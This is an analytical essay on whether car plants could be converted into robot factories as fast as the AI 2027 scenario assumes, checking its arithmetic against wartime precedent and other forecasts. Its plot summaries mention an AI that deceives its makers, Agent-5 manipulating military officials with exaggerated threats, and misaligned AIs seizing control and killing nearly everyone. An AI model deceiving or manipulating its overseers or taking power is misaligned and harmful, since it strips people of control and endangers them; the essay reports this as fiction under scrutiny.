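# How fast car factories could be converted to make robots: the assumption in AI 2027 and similar AGI scenarios

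## What AI 2027 says about car factories and robots

Factory conversion means re-equipping an existing factory to make a different product. It matters to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, because even AIs that outthink everyone would need machines to act on the physical world, and new factories take years to build. Forecasters can predict many robots soon after such AIs arrive if they assume that car plants will switch to making them. *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, makes this assumption. In it, superintelligent AIs oversee an industrial build-up that produces a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* uses the conversion of American industry in the Second World War as its model, and assumes that superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best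 human at every cognitive task, would convert factories several times faster than was done then.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the AI 2027 project. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who redrafted the text to make it more engaging. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The experts singled out in the foreword come from AI governance and technical AI work, not from manufacturing.

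The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to October 2027, when a committee from the company and the government must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee keeps using the AI, and AIs with goals their makers didn't intend kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts that AI down and rebuilds on a more transparent design, and humans stay in charge.

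Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the scenario as one of many possible futures. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that a single ending might have made the team look more confident than they were. He also said they tried to get the most important points right, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. So the team probably means to defend the claim that industry would grow rapidly after superintelligence, while the figure of a million robots a month is closer to an illustration.

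### The dates, and what does not depend on them

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI. Their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* put those medians at December 2030 and January 2035 as of January 2026. A month later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%.

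The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

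These revisions don't affect the claim about factories, because that claim is conditional. AI 2027 holds that if superintelligence exists, and if people let it run the work, factories will be converted several times faster than they were in the 1940s. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2060 can still accept this. Evidence that AI is progressing on schedule therefore doesn't make the claim about factories more likely to be true. The date does matter in a smaller way, because ten more years of robot manufacturing would give superintelligence more suitable plants and more suppliers to start with.

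### The race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI, Agent-5, reaches superintelligence in December 2027. By mid-2028 OpenBrain has released it to the public, and officials almost always take its advice. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and it promises weapons to match them within a few months. Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing.

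Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where they waive regulation and let AI centrally plan new factories and laboratories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to the zones for high pay and equity, and Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes to building more capacity. By the end of 2028, output has reached a million new robots a month. In Lifland's summary on AXRP, the AIs first direct humans to build things, and the robots those humans build then put up more factories, which make more robots.

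This part of AI 2027 doesn't mention car factories. The workers in the zones build new plants, and conversion appears only in an appendix. The scenario also doesn't specify whether the million is American output alone or both countries' combined.

### The slowdown ending

AI 2027 mentions car factories in the slowdown ending, in the chapter for February 2028. The United States and China announce their special economic zones that month. By then OpenBrain has an AI called Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The new robots are designed at superhuman speed, helped by large robot fleets that Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose Tesla and other companies will have built by 2027. Physical work causes the delays, because someone has to buy and assemble equipment and then make and move the machines.

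AI 2027 addresses this obstacle with a short calculation. American plants build about a million cars a month, so buying and converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, begins to do this. A fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for the factories, and the factories' owners compete to become partners because they expect large profits. Total production of the new kinds of robot is then on course to reach a million a month by the middle of the year.

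The calculation assumes that a converted factory makes one robot for each car it would have made, and AI 2027 gives no reason for this assumption. At one robot per car, making the forecast million robots a month would take the whole American car industry. OpenBrain starts with a tenth of it, enough for about 100,000 robots a month. The other 900,000 would have to come from further conversions, new plants, or robots that are much easier to make than cars.

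| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Special economic zones | In place around mid-2028 | Announced February 2028, running by May |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |

In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, it is due to reach that rate about two months after superintelligence and four or five months after the first conversions begin, so the factories ramp up faster in the ending where AI develops more slowly. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on either date, and Lifland does not. When his interviewer on AXRP asked why the AIs in the race ending wait two years after superintelligence before taking over, he replied that the team did not feel strongly about the exact number.

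Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the slowdown ending has assembly lines converting faster than they ever have. They find this plausible because superintelligences direct the whole process, showing each worker by video call which piece goes where while also talking to every supplier by phone. As a precedent, they cite a remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They take the remark "with a massive grain of salt", and add that they would otherwise project much faster growth. The precedent is also indirect, since a data centre houses computers that somebody else has already manufactured. The explanation doesn't quite fit the timing either, because in the story the conversions start two months before there is any superintelligence to direct them.

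### Wartime conversion as the model

AI 2027 states the idea most fully in "Robot economy doubling times", an appendix to both endings. According to the appendix, the United States and many other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks during the Second World War, redirected raw materials from consumer goods to military ones, and rerouted their transport networks accordingly. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine something similar but faster after superintelligence.

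The plan in AI 2027 starts with converting existing factories to mass-produce robots, which superintelligences have designed to be better and cheaper than today's. These robots help build newer, more efficient factories and laboratories, which produce more robots of greater sophistication, which build still more advanced factories. The cycle repeats until the combined robot economy of all the zones is as large as the human economy. It must then find its own raw materials and energy, and AI 2027 assumes it will already have stockpiled mining equipment and solar panels to do so. Before that point, it relies largely on the human economy's mines and suppliers. Factory conversion happens in this early period, so a converted plant would depend on whatever parts and materials ordinary industry could deliver.

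In a note, AI 2027 says that conversion in its story goes about five times faster than it did in World War II. It calls this a reasonable guess at what a million superintelligences could manage, taking bottlenecks into account, and adds, "Of course we are very uncertain." The note gives no estimate of how long conversion took in the war, so the factor of five can't be translated into a number of months.

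Most of the appendix is about a different speed, how quickly the robot economy doubles once it is running. In AI 2027, a self-sufficient zone economy doubles in about a year. Trade with the human economy shortens that time, especially at the start, when there is plenty of existing equipment to buy or cannibalise. The appendix's reference points range from the present world economy, which doubles every twenty years or so, to a hypothetical artificial alga that doubles twice a day. Over the few years of the story, growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which works out to a doubling every seven or eight months.

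The speed of conversion is separate from the speed of doubling. Each plant is converted once, and this supplies the first large batch of robots. The doublings start from that batch. If conversion took two years longer than AI 2027 assumes, the doublings could still be as fast as it projects, but they would start two years later.

### What counts as a robot

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the figure of a million robots a month is a total across all the new kinds of robot. AI 2027 lists general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. According to a note, many of the "robots" cannot move about and are really new kinds of machine tool or laboratory equipment, such as extremely precise metal 3D printers. Most of the rest work in factories and on construction sites, but the total also includes drones and missiles for the military. The race ending has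 no such list, but the word presumably covers the same things there.

How hard the number is to reach depends heavily on the mix of robots. American plants already build a million cars a month, so if most of the million robots were self-driving cars, the plants would need new electronics and software but very little conversion. Humanoids would be much harder. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for torque at a robot's joints, caps humanoid output at roughly 500,000 a year, about thirty times what manufacturers now make. A million humanoids a month would be twenty-four times that cap, although Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

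So the headline figure cannot be checked on its own. Showing that a million humanoids a month is impossible would not refute AI 2027, which never forecast that many. Factories already make small drones in great numbers, but that does not show that a car plant could switch to making humanoids.

### What converting a car plant involves

In a typical car plant, huge presses stamp sheet metal into panels, using dies shaped for each panel. Robots weld the panels into a body shell while fixtures hold them in position. The shell goes through a paint shop and then along a final assembly line, where workers fit the engine or battery, the wiring, the seats, the glass and thousands of smaller parts. Outside suppliers make most of those parts, and many have tooled their factories specifically for the model that the plant builds.

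A robot maker could make good use of a car plant's building, power supply, loading docks and overhead cranes, and of a workforce used to assembling complicated things at a steady rate. It would have little use for the presses that stamp out doors, or for the dies and welding fixtures, which fit only one car body. The motors, reducers and sensors in a humanoid come from firms that do not currently supply car plants with nearly enough of them, so these suppliers would also have to convert or expand.

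Retooling means replacing or resetting the machines, dies, fixtures and line layout inside a plant, as car makers routinely do for a new model. Conversion means changing a plant over to a different product, which is a larger change that includes retooling. A new-build plant is built on an empty site, like most of the factories in the zones in AI 2027's race ending.

The first unit is the first finished product to leave the plant. Volume output is production at or near the rate the owners planned for. The ramp is the period of rising output in between, when workers learn the job and engineers find out which machines and suppliers cannot keep up. It can last a year or more. Suppose a plant stops making cars in January, finishes one robot in July and reaches its planned rate the following July. The conversion took six months if measured to the first unit, or eighteen if measured to volume output.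 AI 2027 forecasts a monthly rate of production, so the relevant time is eighteen months.

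## How the authors arrived at one year

AI 2027 gives no calculation for the speed of conversion. The reasoning comes from *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that came out on the same day as the scenario, with Alexander and Kokotajlo as the guests. Alexander recounted a recent argument between the two of them. They estimated that output would reach a million robots a month about a year after superintelligences start wanting robots, and they had argued over whether that was possible. The case for it went roughly like this:

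1. An AI company could buy the factories. OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined.
2. The fastest conversion they could find in history happened in the Second World War. It took about three years from the decision to start until the factories were producing a bomber an hour.
3. Superintelligences could do this three times faster.
4. So it would take them about a year.

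The three-year figure comes from a single plant, which Alexander identifies in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* as Willow Run, a bomber factory that the government asked Ford to build. On the podcast he talked mostly about the government buying car factories and converting them, and mentioned only in passing that car companies also built new ones. Although the figure is used as a precedent for the speed of conversion, Willow Run was built new.

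The three years do at least run to volume output, which is the right end point for a forecast of monthly production.

But the argument only produces a length of time. It doesn't say how many robots the converted factories would make. A plant that turned out a bomber every hour, day and night, would make about 720 a month, whereas a million robots a month is nearly 1,400 an hour. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year by AI 2027's figure, or 62,500 a month. At one robot per car, sixteen factories of that size would all have to finish converting within the same year. Alexander leaves the number of robots to an article by Ben Todd, *How quickly could robots scale up?*

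Alexander himself is sceptical of automation this fast, though he says in *My Takeaways* that he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics". He told Patel that he saw only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as they do in the scenario. The speed was Kokotajlo's estimate, and Alexander was defending it against people who would rule it out completely.

### Why three times faster

Alexander expects a speed-up mainly because the wartime effort was "kind of a comedy of errors", with silly mistakes that superintelligences wouldn't make. He also expects them to be good at logistics and at getting through bureaucracy. And he thinks an arms race with China would make the government speed up the conversion.

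The arms race shouldn't count towards the factor of three, because Willow Run already had the equivalent. Alexander says that plant went up so quickly because of near-unlimited money, near-unlimited government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. Superintelligences would need most of this just to match Willow Run's three years. To finish in one year, they would have to save 24 of the 36 months by making fewer mistakes and organising the work better. Alexander doesn't estimate how many months Willow Run lost to mistakes.

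The factor is also an average over the whole job, including any parts that can't be sped up. Suppose, for illustration, that nine of the 36 months were spent waiting for machine tools, and that superintelligences would have to wait just as long. To finish in twelve months, they would have to do the other 27 months of work in three, which is nine times as fast. AI 2027 says that its factor of five takes bottlenecks into account. If so, the AIs must be much more than five times as fast at whatever they can speed up.

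Alexander also attached a condition to the factor, "if everything goes right". *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, criticizes the whole scenario in a way that applies well here. The AI 2027 team wrote the story by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. People who plan building projects this way usually finish late, because each step seems likely to go smoothly but some don't. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

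The standard remedy is to look at how long similar projects took, including the time lost to errors. Alexander starts with one such project but then subtracts the time lost to errors. That may be fair if superintelligences would avoid those errors. But they would presumably make some new ones while working with unfamiliar robots and newly hired workers, and the estimate leaves no time for these.

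### Tesla's output and the carmakers' price

Alexander guessed on air that Tesla makes about a quarter of a million cars a month. Kokotajlo replied that the forecast of a million a month was "only 4x" that, and that this was just Tesla. Alexander's guess was too high. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports 1,773,443 vehicles for 2024, or about 148,000 a month, so the forecast is nearly seven times Tesla's output. Even in the last quarter of 2023, the best of the five listed in Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2024 Update*, the company made only 165,000 a month. Production has hardly changed since 2024, as Tesla's quarterly releases report 1,324,535 vehicles for the first three quarters of 2026, or about 147,000 a month.

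This error matters little, since American plants together do make about a million cars a month. The larger problem is that Tesla's figure is for cars. Epoch AI estimates that 500,000 humanoids a year would be about thirty times current production, which implies that manufacturers now make around 1,400 a month. A million a month would be about 700 times that. AI 2027's million includes vehicles and machine tools, so 700 overstates the increase needed in the scenario, but on the podcast Alexander talked specifically about using the car factories to make humanoids.

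He mentioned a million robots a month because of Wright's law, the observation that costs fall by a steady percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. A company making robots at that rate would quickly get very good at it. This suggests that reaching that rate would matter a lot, but it doesn't make the rate easier to reach.

The claim about money holds up better. In April 2025 OpenAI had just raised funds at a valuation of about $300 billion, while General Motors and Ford were together worth less than $100 billion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the company at roughly four times its 2025 value. OpenAI would therefore still be worth more than the two carmakers combined even if their shares had tripled since.

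In AI 2027, OpenBrain pays for factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares, which works out at less than $100 billion. At OpenAI's current valuation, $100 billion would be 8% of the company. That is a lot to give up, but a company with superintelligence to sell could probably raise the money.

Someone who bought every American carmaker would still not own the suppliers, or the many car plants in the United States that belong to Toyota, Honda, Hyundai and other foreign companies. But Alexander is right that a lack of money is unlikely to hold up conversion.

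### Three times or five times

The speed-up factor is three on the podcast but about five in the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same day. Neither source mentions the other's figure.

The table divides 36 months by each factor, and also by ten, the speed-up in Jensen Huang's remark about Elon Musk's data centre. In the race ending, conversions could start in December 2027, when Agent-5 becomes superintelligent, or in mid-2028, when the special economic zones appear. In the slowdown ending, they start in February 2028. The table uses the first of the month for each start date and July for mid-2028.

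| Speed-up factor | Time needed | From December 2027 | From July 2028 | From February 2028 (slowdown ending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | December 2030 | July 2031 | February 2031 |
| 3 | 12 months | December 2028 | July 2029 | February 2029 |
| 5 | 7.2 months | July 2028 | February 2029 | September 2028 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | March 2028 | October 2028 | May 2028 |

In the race ending, robot output is a million a month by the end of 2028. A factor of three matches that date if the count starts in December 2027, and a factor of five matches it if the count starts in late May 2028, which is close to mid-2028. So the two factors may describe the same forecast with different starting points. This is an inference from the dates, and neither Alexander nor AI 2027 offers it as an explanation. It fits what Alexander said on air, since he counted the year from when the superintelligences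 start wanting robots, which could be months before anybody gave them a factory.

If the inference is right, a factor of five is the fairer comparison with the war. The wartime count starts when the government asked for a bomber plant. The closest equivalent in the race ending is the creation of the zones. Counting from December 2027 instead gives the AIs about six months of preparation that the factor of three doesn't reflect.

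The slowdown ending fits neither factor. Output in that ending is due to reach a million a month four or five months after conversions begin, which is seven to nine times faster than three years. Yet its appendix repeats the note about a factor of five word for word. The note would be right only if the wartime conversion had taken about two years rather than three.

These numbers may also differ because nobody tried to make them agree. Alexander was talking off the cuff, and AI 2027 describes its factor as a guess. The difference between a threefold and a fivefold speed-up is only about five months. Whether there is a large speed-up at all matters much more. At the wartime pace, plants that began converting in December 2027 would reach volume output in December 2030, two years later than at three times that pace.

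### Robots and bombers

Patel objected that bombers were presumably much less sophisticated than humanoid robots. Alexander answered that the bomber factories of the time were also much less sophisticated than modern car factories. Patel began a point about the speed of conversion but switched to an example from medicine, and they never finished the argument.

Alexander treats sophistication as a general quality, so that an advanced factory is already nearly able to make an advanced product. This is partly right, because a modern car plant has programmable robots, precise measuring equipment and technicians who can maintain them. But much of what makes the plant advanced is specific to cars. Being able to weld a body shell to within a millimetre is not much help in making a robot's hand. A highly automated plant might take longer to convert, because there is more equipment to remove, reprogram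 and test. Alexander also leaves out the suppliers, who would have to make the hardest parts.

Patel's objection is also incomplete, because he didn't explain why converting to a more complex product should take longer. A humanoid is far smaller than a bomber, and its designers could make it easy to assemble. If the difficulty is mostly in making the motors and reducers, a car plant might convert quickly and then stand idle waiting for parts.

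Patel's medical example makes this point about parts more generally. He imagined a million superintelligences in the 1960s, ordered to cure cancer. If the cure depended on a detailed computer simulation of a cell, they would first have to invent modern chips and then work through forty years of improvements in chipmaking. Alexander replied that problems usually have more than one solution, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest bottlenecks. For robots, this might mean designing a joint that doesn't need a precision reducer. The reply is sensible, but the new joint would need testing and its own factory, and Alexander's one-year calculation has no separate allowance for either.

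Kokotajlo had a different reason for optimism. Several companies were already producing humanoids in 2025, and he expected more humanoids, cheaper and better, by 2027. Patel himself suggested that robots might by now be mostly a software problem. This progress would help a lot if the converted plants made robots that companies already knew how to make. But in AI 2027 the plants make new models designed by superintelligences, which would bring new production problems.

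Kokotajlo also asked Patel how long an army of superintelligences, starting in early 2028, would take to build a robot economy that could keep running if every human died. Patel said he would need to work through the numbers, but guessed 2040. Kokotajlo summed up their disagreement as ten years against one. The argument from the bomber plant can't support his one-year figure here, because it concerns only how soon converted factories reach volume output. Those factories would still depend on human miners, suppliers and power companies. Even in the race ending, the AIs don't get rid of the humans until 2030.

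### A car factory's own weight in cars

Kokotajlo and colleagues separately estimate how long a robot economy that can reproduce itself would take to double in size, and this estimate, like the one for converting factories, is about a year. They point out that a car plant takes less than a year to produce cars weighing about as much as the plant itself, and suggest that an all-robot economy directed by superintelligence might copy itself as quickly.

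The authors didn't have a weight for a car factory, so they estimated one from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor, or about 0.13 tons per square foot. At that density, Tesla's 4.5-million-square-foot Shanghai factory would weigh about 593,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars, so it produces its own estimated weight in a little under five months.

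AI 2027 is more cautious, saying only that the factory probably weighs well under a million tons. At a full million tons, it would need eight months. Factories contain heavy presses and thick foundations, so a skyscraper may be a poor guide to their weight. But the estimate's arithmetic is still sound, since the Shanghai plant would have to be two and a half times as dense as the Empire State Building for the answer to reach a year.

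But an assembly plant doesn't make most of what it ships. To find out how long the whole system takes to produce its own weight, one would have to add the weight of the suppliers' factories, steel mills, mines and power stations, or at least the share of each that serves the plant. The system would take a year if these together weighed one and a half times as much as the plant, and about four years if they weighed nine times as much. AI 2027 doesn't estimate their weight.

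The calculation also counts the wrong product. A factory that makes its own weight in cars still hasn't produced the concrete, presses and machine tools needed for another factory. An economy that reproduced itself would have to make all of these in the right proportions, and a ton of machine tools is much harder to produce than a ton of cars.

Kokotajlo and colleagues partly recognise this dependence. They expect that by the time the robot economy outgrew human mines, superintelligences would have found new deposits and better ways of processing ore. Early on, the robot economy could grow quickly by using existing mines instead of building its own. But that early growth would depend on how much ordinary industry can supply, which can't be inferred from the weight of a car factory.

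The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the assumption of one robot per car. If the Shanghai plant switched to making 750,000 humanoids a year, each weighing 70 kilograms, its annual output would be about 52,500 tons, and it would take eleven years to make its own weight in robots. To keep producing 1.5 million tons a year, it would have to make nearly thirty robots for every car it used to make.

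## What other scenarios and forecasts assume

Some other forecasters expect a converted plant to make many robots for every car it used to make, because they measure its capacity by weight. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised the Open Philanthropy foundation, reasoned this way in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, did the calculation in his January 2025 article *How quickly could robots scale up?* Kokotajlo responded with his own guesses in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, the discussion of Todd's article on the forum LessWrong.

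Two other forecasts start from growth rates. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in its research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) how quickly robots could double in number once they build each other. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) uses government statistics to make a similar estimate for a whole automated economy in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

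| Forecast | Starting point | Converts car plants? | Output and time | Speed-up factor | Assumes superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Over 60 million cars a year | Yes, the whole industry | A billion robots a year, no date | Faster than the war, no figure | Yes |
| Todd | 90 million cars and 10,000 humanoids a year | Yes, the whole industry | A billion robots a year, perhaps within 5 years | None (2 to 10 with superintelligence) | No |
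| Kokotajlo's comment, first guess | 10,000 humanoids a year | Yes | A billion a year after 5 years | None | No |
| Kokotajlo's comment, second guess | 10,000 humanoids a year | Yes | A billion a year after about 1 year | About 5 | Yes |
| AI 2027 | A million cars a month in the US | Yes, a tenth of plants at first | A million robots a month, 2 to 12 months after superintelligence | 5 | Yes |
| Forethought | Fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever built | Existing capital in general | Robots double in about a year | 2 to 4, in one of two methods | Abundant AI labour, superhuman in places |
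| Binder | Almost no autonomous robots | Existing industry in general | Tens of millions of robots within a few years | None | No |

These forecasts probably agree with each other more than independent ones would. When Todd posted his estimate on LessWrong, he said it would not be very new to anyone who had followed Shulman. Kokotajlo was commenting on Todd, Alexander cites Todd, and Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting one of its two methods. So the forecasts rely on only two arguments, one about the weight of cars and one about how fast machines can make more machines.

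### A billion robots by weight

To explain how AIs that exist only on servers could affect the physical world, Shulman proposed converting the car industry to make robots. At the time, manufacturers made a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year and earned tens of billions of dollars from them, while car makers made over 60 million cars and took in more than two trillion dollars. He pointed out that American industry had converted over several years in the Second World War, without superhuman management at every step. If the converted plants produced the same mass of robots as they had of cars, he said, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

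This interview already contains much of AI 2027's race ending. AIs coach untrained workers through phones and headsets, the workers do the manual work, and the robots they build gradually replace them. Shulman expected the robots to do more physical work than people within a year. He also said robot hands were probably the scarcest component, because companies made them only in very small runs.

Todd's calculation has three steps:

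1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms.
2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight of robots would be about 1.7 billion.
3. Converted plants would be less efficient, so Todd halves this. The result is about 840 million, which he rounds to a billion a year.

The halving is a guess, and Todd asks readers who know about manufacturing to tell him how feasible the whole idea is. Shulman also reached a total of one billion, but he assumed fewer cars and no loss of efficiency, so their totals match partly by coincidence.

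By Todd's figures, a plant would make about nine robots for each car it gave up, whereas AI 2027 assumes one. At that rate, the plants that OpenBrain converts in the slowdown ending would make about 940,000 robots a month instead of 100,000, almost the whole million. AI 2027 doesn't make this argument.

Weight is a poor measure of how many robots a car plant could make. Most of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces of metal, and a press can stamp out a door in seconds, while small moving parts account for most of the cost and difficulty of making a robot. A plant that finishes one car a minute would have to finish a robot about every seven seconds to make nine robots per car, with every motor, cable and sensor in place. The owners could fit several robot lines into the space of one car line, but they would have to build most of the new lines from scratch.

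A reader who commented under Todd's article made the related objection that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on suppliers across a whole region, and one missing part can shut them down. Robots also need finer tolerances than cars, and someone would have to calibrate each one after assembly. The reader concluded that the scale-up would take twenty years.

I would not put much weight on the twenty years. The reader compares humanoid robots to medical robots and chipmaking equipment that cost around three million dollars apiece. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and a robot that stacks boxes doesn't need a surgeon's precision. But the points about suppliers and calibration don't depend on that comparison, and Todd's calculation has no step for either.

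### What conversion is worth to Todd's forecast

Todd gives less support for his five-year figure than for his figure of a billion robots. For the five years, he only observes that car companies switched to making planes and tanks "in a matter of years" during World War II.

Todd explains what would happen if car factories were not converted. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings. In many individual years, Tesla more than doubled its car production, and at one doubling a year the scale-up would take 17 years. The assumption that car factories can be converted therefore shortens Todd's forecast by at least twelve years, and is the most important assumption he makes.

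Yet Todd also says that Tesla can build a huge new factory in about two years. If so, already having the buildings can't save twelve years. A robot maker with enough money could order a hundred new plants at once and have them in two or three years, if it could find the builders, machine tools and parts. Most companies grow no faster than doubling each year, presumably because they can't find all of these or can't sell the product. Todd thinks selling the robots would not be a problem, because robots that could replace workers would cost under a dollar an hour to run. Converting car factories would reduce the need for builders but would not do much to supply the machine tools or parts.

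None of this assumes help from AI. Todd adds that a scale-up assisted by superintelligence might go two to ten times faster than anything in history, because AIs could manage the construction and the first robots could work on new factories around the clock. He calls this a guess. Dividing his five years by two to ten gives six months to two and a half years. AI 2027's factor of five and Alexander's factor of three both fall within his range of speedups, but the range is wide enough to include most plausible guesses.

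### Kokotajlo's two guesses

Kokotajlo asked for a closer look at the part of Todd's story about repurposing factories, and offered two "wild guesses". The first assumes that humans run everything, as in the Second World War, but that everyone thinks humanoid robots are the key to victory. He concluded from some figures he looked up that production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one or two years, then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that robot production might grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years.

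The conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. Going from 10,000 to a billion takes five tenfold increases, and by his own account aircraft production had only one before it slowed down. If robot production also rose tenfold in the first year and then doubled each year, it would reach about 1.6 million a year after five years, roughly a 600th of a billion. Todd noticed the problem too, and replied that ten times a year for five years sounded like a lot and that the wartime economy hadn't quite achieved it.

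In Kokotajlo's second guess, superintelligences direct the work and the government waives red tape. He imagines giving them two decades of data from Tesla, Ford, Boston Dynamics and other companies, along with the blueprints for current robots. Within a week they might produce a plan for refitting existing factories to make a million slightly better robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. About a year after superintelligence arrived, production would reach a billion robots a year.

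Kokotajlo's argument for the speed relies mainly on the example of Elon Musk. He thinks SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, moves about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin. He argues that a superintelligence should be at least as far above Musk as Musk is above typical competitors, so it should gain at least as much speed. He also takes the example as evidence that bottlenecks don't slow a well-run company very much.

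The comparison between SpaceX and Blue Origin is the best evidence in the comment because it involves real companies dealing with real suppliers. But it is only one pair of companies, and Kokotajlo picked it because the gap is so large. It also compares a fast company with a slow one, while he needs a comparison with the American war effort, which was already fast. If the wartime factories were closer in speed to SpaceX than to Blue Origin, the baseline would already include much of the fivefold gain.

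The comment may also explain why AI 2027 gives a factor of five when Alexander gave three on the podcast. Kokotajlo guessed five years without superintelligence and one year with it, and Todd replied that a fivefold speed-up sounded plausible to him too. The scenario's factor could well have the same origin. If so, it came from a comparison with the five-year guess, which the aircraft figures don't support, and not from the three years that Alexander took from the bomber plant.

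AI 2027 assumes far fewer robots than the comment does, one million a month rather than 83 million (a billion a year). The lower figure also fits Kokotajlo's aircraft data far better. On the path he described, production without help from AI would reach a million a month after about eight years. At five times that speed, it would take a little over a year and a half. Someone who trusts both the aircraft data and the factor of five should therefore expect roughly what happens in the race ending, perhaps half a year later.

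### Doubts about how fully plants convert

Other commenters in the LessWrong discussion questioned how much of the car industry could switch. One said that not all car plants should convert, because people would still want cars, and would want them more as they became scarce. Others said that a humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, so each kilogram needs more machine time. One proposed counting a kilogram of robot as twice as much work as a kilogram of car.

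Todd replied that half the plants could still make half a billion robots a year, and that this doesn't change the basic picture because his estimate is only meant to be right to within a factor of ten. He also accepted the extra factor of two for difficulty. Halving his unrounded 840 million twice gives 210 million robots a year, well above the 12 million that AI 2027 needs.

These doubts make little difference if weight is the right measure, because what remains of Todd's estimate could fall by nine-tenths and still exceed the number of robots AI 2027 forecasts. That margin doesn't help if weight is the wrong measure and a shortage of motors and reducers would limit production.

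Todd mentions a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current production of lithium for their batteries, and he thinks lithium could become a limit above 100 million robots a year. That is eight times the rate in AI 2027, so lithium probably wouldn't prevent the scenario's rate. Another commenter worried about chips and about neodymium, a metal in the magnets of electric motors, because data centres already strain the supply of both.

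The discussion also returned to Patel's question of how much a factory would have to change. One commenter suspected that wartime car and aircraft factories differed much less than a car factory and a modern robotics factory do. The reply was that cars and humanoids use the same basic components, such as batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and that neither needs a clean room or exotic materials. Robot makers can even do without one very expensive machine that car makers need, the giant press that casts large parts of a car body.

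The last point works against conversion as much as for it. If robots don't need the most expensive machine in a car plant, they are easier to make than they look. But the less a robot resembles a car, the less of a head start a car plant gives. Even when cars and robots use the same kind of component, they may need different versions of it. For example, a motor that drives a car's wheels is far too large for a robot's elbow.

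### Robots that double every year

Forethought describes what it calls an industrial explosion in three stages, without reference to cars. In the first, AIs direct human workers, and physical output might rise about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers and run factories that make more robots. In the third, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms, and the stock of these machines doubles in days or weeks. AI 2027's converted car plants belong to the first stage and the start of the second.

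Forethought estimates how long the first doubling of robots would take in two ways. The first is based on how long physical capital takes to produce its own value. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought prints both figures as billions, which is evidently a mistake.) If they made only more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by superhumanly smart AIs might make this two to four times faster, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

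The other way is to ask how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as the average person, would do the work of six people and earn $240,000 a year. It costs about $100,000 to make, so it would earn that back in five months.

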